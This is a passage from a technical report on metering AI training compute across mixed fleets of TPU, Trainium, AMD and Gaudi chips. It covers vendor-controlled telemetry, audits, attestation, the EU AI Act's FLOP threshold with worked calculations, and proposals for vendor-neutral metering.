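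Large operators have also built their own layers. A talk at @Scale (2022) introduced asicmon, which uses a special language to describe each accelerator to the monitoring software. This cut the time needed to add a new accelerator from months to weeks. Someone still had to write the description, and putting two utilization figures in a common format does not make them equivalent.

### Energy has a shared unit

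Energy is easier to standardize because it has a physical unit, so readings from different vendors' chips can be added together. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for common hardware metrics* defines hw.energy as the energy a component has consumed, in joules, and OpenLIT collects it from Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs.

Users still need to check what each sensor covers, because one vendor's may cover the whole board and another's only the chip. Counters can also reset to zero. *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) notes that Nvidia's energy counter, which PAPI can read, gives millijoules since the driver was last reloaded. A meter that subtracts one reading from the next must detect these resets, or it could record negative energy use.

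## Chips whose vendor also runs the data center and the telemetry

When someone rents a TPU or a Trainium chip in the cloud, the chip sits in the vendor's data center, and its readings pass through the vendor's software to the vendor's dashboard. A regulator who wanted to know how much computing the chip did would have to trust the vendor at nearly every step. Since 2026, though, Google has also delivered TPUs to other companies' data centers, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips from late 2027.

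### From the chip to an outsider

When a customer repeats the reference multiplication all day on a rented TPU, Google's runtime, LibTPU, reports the duty cycle, and a program called the AI Telemetry Collector collects it. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs*, the collector gets some readings from the runtime while a job is active and others, including TensorCore utilization, directly from the device at any time. It labels them with the customer's project and virtual machine (the isolated computer the customer rents), then sends them to Cloud Monitoring, Google's dashboard service. A regulator sees the readings only if the customer or Google shares them.

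The path on Trainium is similar. Amazon's driver and runtime supply the figures, and neuron-monitor prints them on the customer's virtual machine. A customer who wants them in CloudWatch, AWS's dashboard service, has to forward them.

The table compares both paths with a server that a customer owns. It assumes that each vendor writes its own firmware, as is usual.

| Layer | TPU in Google Cloud | Trainium in AWS | AMD or Gaudi server the customer owns |
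|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and driver | Google | Amazon | AMD or Intel |
| Compiler and runtime | Google | Amazon | mostly AMD or Intel |
| Collector | Google's, in the customer's virtual machine | Amazon's, in the customer's virtual machine | customer's choice |
| Dashboard | Google | Amazon, if the customer forwards the readings | customer |
| Building and power | Google | Amazon | customer or its landlord |

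When a customer owns the server, AMD or Intel writes the lower layers of the software but does not run the machine. An inspector could get a clean copy of the driver from AMD and, with the owner's permission, compare it with the installed one. For a TPU in Google Cloud, the clean copy would have to come from Google, which also runs the machine.

Cloud customers also have a good deal of control over the collector. They can change how often it takes readings or replace its configuration file. If the new file doesn't list Cloud Monitoring, Google's dashboard, as a destination, the dashboard stops receiving the data. The collector comes pre-installed only in Google's own operating-system images, so customers who build their own image have to add it. A gap in the telemetry could therefore result from a hidden training run or from a custom image that lacks the collector.

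### What the clouds collect

The table lists the collection details that matter most for a compute meter. The first two rows come from Google Cloud's *Monitor Cloud TPU VMs*, whose metric list dates from 12 February 2026.

| Reading | Interval | Longest delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXU utilization | 60 seconds | 180 seconds | one worker, which can have several chips |
| TensorCore idle time | 60 seconds | 180 seconds | each chip |
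| TPU machine health | 60 seconds | 420 seconds | one virtual machine, with the physical machine's ID |
| Purchased and available chips | 60 seconds | 360 seconds | chips in extended reservations |
| neuron-monitor on Trainium | 5 seconds, adjustable | none stated | each core in use |

A delay of a few minutes is harmless when measuring utilization. The time between samples matters more. Google Cloud describes MXU utilization as a "current" percentage, so a reading taken once a minute may miss whatever happens during the rest of that minute.

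Idle time also covers the gaps between samples. The value returns to zero whenever the TensorCore is in use and then starts to rise again, so a reading of 300 seconds means that the core has done nothing for five minutes. This cannot give a FLOP count, but a verifier could use it to remove idle chips from an upper bound on FLOPs. The verifier would first need to check the unit. Google Cloud lists it as seconds, but its instructions for a 24-hour alert use a threshold of 86,400,000, which is 24 hours in milliseconds and about 2.7 years in seconds.

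Google Cloud also offers a metric for whole groups of chips, utilized_chips, which adds up the fractional utilization of all active chips. A thousand chips at 40% would give 400. Google Cloud doesn't specify whether the fraction is a share of peak throughput or a duty cycle. If it is a share of peak and the chips are TPU v6es, a value of 400 means they are performing about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in bf16, or 3.2 × 10²² FLOP in a day. If it is a duty cycle, the same calculation gives only an upper bound. Cloud Monitoring defines TensorCore utilization more clearly, as the number of operations performed divided by the number the core could have performed. This supports interpreting tensorcore_util as a share of peak.

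Neither of Google Cloud's guides gives a retention period, so a verifier who needs a year's total would be wise to copy the readings as they arrive. Customers decide how long to keep readings from neuron-monitor.

Customers see the readings for their own projects. Google, as the operator, can also see which customer had each machine, how much power the building used and what its own teams ran. Those records would be more useful to a regulator than any customer's dashboard, but only Google can produce them.

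### TPUs have left Google's buildings

Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent Alphabet, did not name the buyers or describe the terms. Google still keeps most of its TPUs for its own use or its cloud.

The business has grown since. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reported nearly 100 TPU customers, without separating those who own chips from those who rent them. The two new models are aimed more at private data centers than at the cloud, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026).

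Several other companies now use TPUs on a large scale or plan to host them:

- Meta runs AI models on TPUs in production, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* places the chips in Meta's own buildings.
- Anthropic has ordered at least a million TPUs, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Information reports that Google turned to the data center startup Fluidstack to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic, after talks with the cloud companies CoreWeave and Crusoe had largely failed.
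- Crux AI, a new cloud company led by a former Google executive, will offer TPUs in data centers that it builds, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026).
- Oracle plans to offer TPUs in 2027, which would make it the first rival cloud to do so, according to Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*.

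Who controls the telemetry in these arrangements probably depends on contracts that are not public. Technically, whoever administers the host computers can decide where the readings go. Google's collector can already send them to a Prometheus server instead of Google's dashboard, so Meta could keep its readings to itself if it runs its own hosts. Oracle and Crux AI would presumably replace Google as operator and hold the readings for their customers' jobs. Google would still write the runtime and the compiler, so two companies would have records that an outsider could compare, such as Google's list of chips delivered and Oracle's list of chips in use.

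### Trainium is still run by Amazon

Trainium is not yet on sale outside AWS, but some of the chips may already be in customers' buildings. AWS offers AI Factories, installations that can include Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. The customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the equipment, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). AWS therefore presumably controls the operator's telemetry, as it does in its own data centers. But the customer can measure the electricity, which gives an outsider a second source of data that Amazon does not control.

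Amazon is due to begin selling Trainium directly to customers in late 2027, at first as complete systems, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Amazon's engineers are already testing Trainium in data centers that AWS did not build. Once customers own and run the systems, they will probably control the readings much as the owner of an AMD server does, though Amazon may offer to manage the machines for them.

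Amazon's chip group has also moved further from its cloud business. Since December 2025, it has been part of an organization that reports to Amazon's chief executive instead of the head of AWS (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, 2026). A regulator can therefore question two sets of managers, but both still work for Amazon.

### Consistent readings from an interested party

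A single operator can meter a large fleet far more consistently than a regulator could by collecting figures from hundreds of chip owners. Google can apply one definition of each metric to every TPU of a generation and knows when it changes the software. It can also compare the telemetry with its bills.

A customer who rents 1,000 TPU v6e chips for 30 days pays for 720,000 chip-hours. At peak bf16 speed, the chips could perform 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. If telemetry is missing for 100,000 of the chip-hours, at most 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in that format could have gone unrecorded. The customer could switch off the telemetry collector, but the vendor would still bill for the chip-hours.

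Bills are fairly trustworthy because customers object to paying for hours they did not use, and operators lose money on hours they don't charge for. This protection disappears when the operator uses its own chips. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, according to Vahdat. Amazon also develops AI models, the latest of which is Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model described by Xie and colleagues. TechSpot notes that one Amazon executive, Peter DeSantis, oversees both its chips and its models.

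If a rule limited training compute, Google would report its own compliance using software it wrote, on chips it designed, in data centers that outsiders need its permission to enter. Nothing suggests that Google or Amazon falsifies readings, but an outsider could not detect falsification from the readings alone.

### Electricity and heat

Electricity use is the easiest thing to check from outside, because the power company has its own meter. If an operator reported that a building full of TPUs was idle in March, but the electricity bill showed nearly full load, at least one of the records would be wrong.

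Cooling data offers a second measurement of the same energy, since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat:

heat removed per second = water flow × specific heat of water × temperature rise

If 100 kilograms of water pass through the cooling system every second and warm up by 10 °C, they carry away about 4.2 megawatts of heat. An electricity meter that showed only 2 megawatts would suggest a second, unreported supply. But the operator usually owns the cooling sensors, so an inspector would need to install separate ones or at least test the existing ones.

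Energy data can show that a building was busy, but not whose job was running. Like Gaudi's power readings, it gives at most an upper bound on the FLOP performed.

### Bills and job records

Billing and job records can show who had which chips and for how long. Google Cloud says its audit logs, for example, record who created or deleted a TPU virtual machine and when. For the operator's own work, an auditor would need the internal job scheduler's records instead.

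The useful test is whether all the chip-hours add up. Suppose a data center has 10,000 TPU v6e chips, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days:

| Use | Chip-hours, million |
|---|---|
| Billed to customers | 5.0 |
| Operator's own logged jobs | 1.5 |
| Idle or under repair | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | 0.3 |

Up to 10²⁴ FLOP of bf16 computation could have been run during the unexplained hours, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The method used here is the same as the "compute accounting" proposed for international agreements. Its weak point is the total number of chips, because the sum leaves out any chip missing from the inventory. Delivery records from the manufacturer would help, though Google is one of the two companies behind the manufacturing of TPUs.

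### Audits and rented chips

An auditor with access to the building could count the chips and test their telemetry. The auditor would choose machines at random, run the reference multiplication a few thousand times on each and see whether the readings match. If the operator had altered the software on 1% of its machines, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered machine.

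Anyone who rents a TPU or a Trainium chip can run a weaker version of this test today. It could show whether the readings are accurate for ordinary customers, but not whether the operator reports its own jobs honestly. Software that detected the test could also give correct readings during it and false ones afterwards.

### Attested software

*Attestation* is meant to reveal altered software. When a machine starts, a security processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the hardware. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved version.

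The necessary hardware is starting to reach these chips through *confidential computing*, which protects a customer's data even from the operator. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the TPU 8tx, Google's first confidential TPU, uses AMD host processors, probably because Google's audited software for this purpose runs only on that type of processor. This also helps a verifier, because the signature for the host's software would presumably depend on a key in AMD's hardware, so Google could not easily forge it. The verifier would still have to rely on Google to vouch for the TPU itself.

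AWS's counterpart is Nitro v7, which Amazon says provides "Zero Operator Access" for Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Nitro is Amazon's own technology, so an outsider who relied on its signature would be trusting the company under inspection.

Attestation could confirm that a machine ran an approved version of the collector and the runtime. Checking that this version counts correctly would still require a test with a known number of multiplications, and checking that every chip took part would require an inventory of the chips.

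Confidential computing also makes it harder to measure FLOP. An operator that can't see a customer's program can't calculate its FLOP from the compiled code, and has to rely on bills, power and busy time. A meter could avoid this problem by counting FLOP inside the protected environment and releasing only a signed total. This would keep the customer's model private and prevent the operator from changing the total before it is reported.

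## Building one compute total from a mixed fleet

Even if every chip's readings were accurate, a regulator would still have to combine them into one total. The EU's AI Act requires such a total because its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to a model's training as a whole, whichever vendors' chips are used. For a training run near the threshold, the total could fall above or below it depending on which readings are used.

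### Rules in late 2026

The European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose AI model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which revised the Act and has been in force since 27 July, leaves the threshold unchanged.

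Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

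The EU may still change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but by April the Commission had not committed to one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

In the US, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists state bills in California, New York and Michigan with thresholds for cost or compute. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That threshold covers integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a meter for California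 would have to add AMD's separate integer count, which a meter for the EU might not need.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither the EU threshold nor the former federal one covers inference. A meter therefore has to separate training from inference on chips that do both. The rules also rely on figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism for checking those figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

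### The Commission's two formulas

The European Commission (2025) explains in guidelines from July 2025 how developers may estimate training compute. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

Total compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s of a chip and U the average utilization. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 H100-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 50% utilization, that is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. But the 50% is an assumption, and the Nvidia training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues surveyed averaged only about 20% MFU. For such jobs, assuming 50% would overstate the total by a factor of about 2.5.

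The architecture-based method counts the operations in the model's design. For many large language models, the usual estimate is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This method needs no readings from the chips, so it works for a mixed fleet.

Developers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They have to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Some of the European Commission's other instructions restrict which chip readings are suitable:

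- Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. This rules out bf16-equivalent totals such as AWS's adjusted_hardware_flops.
- Recomputation to save memory doesn't count, although hardware counters include it.
- Compute for private synthetic data counts, including samples that the developer discards. Evaluations and failed experiments don't count.

Chip counters don't show whether an experiment failed or succeeded. If 5% of a fleet's work went into exploratory runs that the rules exclude, even an exact total for the fleet would overstate the model's compute by about 5%.

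### Twelve thousand chips for 30 days

Suppose a developer trains one model for 30 days on chips from three vendors. The table uses the vendors' advertised peak speeds for dense bf16 arithmetic.

| Chip | Number | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | FLOP at peak, × 10²⁴ | FLOP at 40%, × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 4,000 | 1,307 | 13.55 | 5.42 |
| Google TPU v5p | 4,096 | 459 | 4.87 | 1.95 |
| AWS Trainium2 | 4,096 | 667 | 7.08 | 2.83 |
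| Total | 12,192 | | 25.51 | 10.20 |

At 40% utilization, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The MI300X chips contribute more than half of it, so an error in AMD's reading matters most. If their utilization were 1.5 percentage points lower, the total would fall to the threshold. A utilization of 40% is also ambitious for these chips because it requires each one to run at 523 trillion FLOP/s, 84% of the rate in the independent MI300X measurement mentioned earlier.

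The Commission's formula can give the wrong total for a mixed fleet. For H, developers average the peaks of the different chips, weighted by the number of chips of each type. The guidelines also ask for an average U but don't specify the weights. Suppose the MI300X chips run at 25% and the others at 50%. Weighting U by the number of chips gives an average of 41.8% and a total of 1.07 × 10²⁵. This total is too high because the average gives too little weight to the MI300X chips, which have the highest peak. Developers can avoid the error by applying the formula to each chip type and adding the results, which gives the correct total of 0.94 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

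### The same work through the vendors' tools

Now suppose the true figure is 40% on every chip, but the developer enters whatever the vendors' tools show. Recomputation raises the operations executed to 48% of peak. Programs run 95% of the time, and the MI300X's clock averages 80% of its maximum. A third of the arithmetic on the TPUs and Trainium chips runs in hand-written kernels that the compilers can't count.

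| Reading used for U | MI300X | TPU v5p | Trainium2 | Total, × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model arithmetic, as the EU counts it | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.02 |
| Any program running | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.42 |
| Matrix units busy | 63% | 48% | 48% | 1.43 |
| AMD's operation count, compiler figures for the others | 48% | 32% | 32% | 1.03 |

(The 95% for Trainium2 assumes that AWS's undefined utilization percentage measures busy time.)

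AMD's busy-time figure is 63% because the slow clock makes the work take up more of the time and because AMD leaves out the gaps between kernels. The last row is almost right only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. AMD's counter includes recomputation, and the compilers miss the custom kernels. Without recomputation, the same tools would give 0.86 × 10²⁵, and a fleet that had passed the threshold would appear well below it.

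The permitted error of 30% is wide enough to cover most of these differences. A report of 1.02 × 10²⁵ is acceptable if the true total is anywhere from 0.71 to 1.33 × 10²⁵, and a developer whose true total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ could report 0.79 × 10²⁵ and stay within the margin. Developers must use their best judgement, which forbids choosing the low end on purpose, but a regulator would have trouble proving that someone had. The margin is reasonable for a run of 10²⁶, which is above the threshold either way, but a run close to the threshold could be reported as above or below it.

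### Four designs for a common meter

A meter could combine the fleet's readings in at least four ways. For each, the table lists the expected error and the chips whose tools can supply the necessary readings today.

| Design | Available on | Likely error | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours × peak | every chip | 2.5 times too high at 40% utilization, 5 times at 20% | a trusted inventory |
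| Busy time of the matrix units | Nvidia continuously; AMD, TPU, Trainium and Ascend through profilers | up to a factor of two from the number format, about a third from the clock | number format, actual clock |
| Matrix operations, weighted by precision | AMD and Trainium; TPU and Ascend after testing | a few percent from padding, a third or more from recomputation | continuous collection, full definitions |
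| Static estimates × recorded runs | TPU, Trainium and Ascend; AMD with framework or compiler estimates | almost none for fixed matrix sizes, large for uncounted kernels | a complete log that the developer can't edit |

Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives an upper bound on the fleet's compute. The fleet ran for 8.8 million chip-hours, so it could have performed at most 2.55 × 10²⁵ FLOP in bf16. This bound can't show that the developer passed the 10²⁵ threshold, but it can rule that out for smaller jobs. Even at peak speed, the fleet would need almost 12 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a shorter bf16 run is certainly below the threshold. The bound has to assume the fastest format the chips might have used. If the AMD and AWS chips run FP8 at twice their bf16 rate, the bound rises to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only runs shorter than six and a half days are certain to be below the threshold.

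The same peak figures would matter under treaties that limit speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include numerical thresholds. Their strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One, by Miotti, also prohibits clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The example fleet has a bf16 peak of 9.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would just comply. Switching only the Trainium2 chips to their FP8 peak would raise the total to 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so such a limit means little unless it specifies the number format.

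To tighten the bound, a verifier could multiply it by the best utilization anyone achieves in practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers this option and notes that training runs commonly reach an MFU of around 50%. For the example fleet, this gives 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer can account for only 1.02 × 10²⁵. An honest developer with slightly inefficient software would therefore seem to be hiding 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper suggests that the verifier could help the developer improve its software, perhaps with compensation.

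**Busy time** is a big improvement on chip-hours when the job uses one number format and the meter records the clock speed. Intel documents no busy-time reading for Gaudi's matrix units, so Gaudi can't supply it.

**Matrix operations.** Here the meter would calculate:

total = sum over chips and formats of (weight × conversion factor × reading)

The EU's rules give every floating-point operation a weight of 1. AMD comes closest to supplying what this design needs. On Trainium, a meter would have to trace each program once and count how many times it runs.

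Recomputation is the largest systematic error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which a developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP while its chips execute 1.5 × 10²⁵. A meter could subtract the excess only by using information from the program, so it would no longer depend on the hardware alone.

Combining static estimates with execution records fits the Commission's definition best, because a compiler or formula can exclude recomputation and the execution log can separate training from inference. However, if the log omits one run in ten, the total is about 10% too low, and the estimate itself would not reveal the gap.

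These weaknesses differ enough that combining the designs would work better than using any one alone. The verifier could clear most fleets with little effort by using the bound from chip-hours. For the rest, it could use static estimates for the total and compare them with operation counts on a sample of machines. For Gaudi machines, it would have to use the bound and power readings for the check.

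### Deriving the conversion factors

Calibration means running workloads of known size on each type of chip and deriving a factor that converts its reading into FLOP:

factor = known FLOP ÷ increase in the reading

A thousand reference multiplications would take about 0.8 seconds on an MI300X at peak speed, 1.6 on a Trainium2 and 2.4 on a TPU v5p. The results to expect are:

| Reading | Expected factor | Basis |
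|---|---|---|
| AMD bf16 matrix counter | 512 | AMD's definition |
| Trainium hardware_flops | 1 | AWS's formula |
| TPU v5p count_matmul | 262,144 | inferred from the array size |
| Ascend cube_fops | 1 or 2 | depends on how Huawei counts a multiply-add |

The tests should include small and awkward matrix sizes, every supported format, sparse multiplications, custom kernels, and at least one full training step with and without recomputation. A single large multiplication isn't enough because it hides padding and tests only one format. If the factor stays the same across all the tests, the reading counts operations. If it changes with the format or matrix size, the meter needs that information for every job.

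Suppose a verifier calibrates a TPU's instruction counter on large matrices. The developer then runs a model in which a fifth of the matrix instructions belong to attention and fill only half of the array. The true work is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of what the calibration implies, so the estimate is 11% too high. Calibrating on a model that resembles the developer's would be more accurate, but the developer could change the model afterwards.

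How long a factor stays valid depends on the kind of reading. An operation counter's factor should hold until the vendor releases a new chip or changes the software that reads the counter. A busy-time factor also changes with the clock and the number format. Power factors are the least stable, since they vary with the data, the memory traffic and the cooling as well. The weather can also have a small effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day during Llama 3 training. A sensible rule would be to recalibrate after every change of driver, firmware or profiler, and to repeat the tests on randomly chosen machines in between.

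The calibration machines have to be trustworthy too. Baker and colleagues suggest running workloads on similar hardware in a small, physically secured cluster, but warn that a hidden backdoor in the chips could defeat this. They also worry that a vendor could misstate the chips' peak rates to help a developer from its own country. A verifier could compare the chips with known reference chips, or take one apart layer by layer and scan its circuits.

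Mixed fleets offer another way to cheat, even if the readings are perfectly calibrated. In an example by Baker and colleagues, power readings show how hard two servers worked but not which job each one did. One server could have performed 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 of workload B, and the other 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer claims the 100-FLOP option for both and shows results worth 200 FLOP in total. Each server actually performed 200, so half of the work stays hidden. The remedy is to reject claims that assign jobs to chips so inefficiently that no honest developer would have done it.

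### Proposals for vendor-neutral metering

The most ambitious proposals would put the same metering device next to every vendor's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a second processor that monitors an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Each of these processors would record how much computation went into an intermediate result and attach a "receipt" when the result moves to another chip. Adding up the receipts for a finished model would give the total FLOP used to produce it, even if an MI300X passed its results to a TPU.

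Receipts would connect the computation to a particular model, which none of the four designs fully does. They also have to avoid double counting. If chip A performs 2⁴⁰ FLOP and sends the result to chips B and C, which both pass their work on to chip D, simple addition would count A's work twice. D therefore needs a list of sources as well as a total. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log for a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is very little for a data center.

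Data from outside the system is a harder problem, because a developer could do part of the training on unmetered chips and bring in the results disguised as ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes recording the amount of imported data and a fingerprint of it. An inspector could examine this record, but it wouldn't show how much computation produced the data. The design would also still need vendor-specific readings. The paper suggests counting FLOP using performance counters, scans of the kernel code or power use, so the second processor would need a conversion factor for each chip.

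*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tamper-proof caps that would stop chips after they had performed a set number of FLOP. A mixed fleet shows why the cap should apply to the job instead of the chip. If 10²⁵ FLOP were divided equally among the 12,192 chips in the example, each could perform 8.2 × 10²⁰. At 40% utilization, the MI300X chips would reach that limit in 18 days, when the whole fleet had performed only 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The TPUs could continue for another month. To cap the job, the chips would need a shared allowance and a secure way to communicate across vendors.

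Critics doubt that on-chip metering will be ready soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies it as still requiring research and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. It also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread. Reusing existing counters would be the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined cheat, because vendors built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. The survey therefore favors adapted counters for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties.

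*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) gives a similarly skeptical assessment of current hardware. Even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, so the paper proposes inferring activity from timing and memory measurements. These need no special security hardware, and the paper reports that they work under noisy and virtualized conditions. They could help confirm that a chip is busy, but a verifier would still need another source for the FLOP total.

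Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the computation used to develop a system, including recomputation and abandoned branches of a training run, because every exclusion gives developers room to lower the total. Under their approach, the example fleet's total would be 1.22 × 10²⁵, not 1.02 × 10²⁵. The approach would suit hardware counters, but two developers could train the same model and report different totals because one had less memory and so had to recompute more.

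Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could matter far more. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train the stronger model, but the final version excludes it. A developer could therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP to train one model, distill it into a second with a tenth as much, and report only 10²⁴ for the second, even if it measured both runs perfectly.

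Casper and colleagues also propose a separate threshold for development cost, which could trigger the same duties as the compute threshold. Costs for AMD, Google and Amazon chips can be added together, and an auditor can check them against invoices. Cost would be a less reliable measure for companies that make their own chips, since Google, for example, could choose what it charges itself for a TPU.
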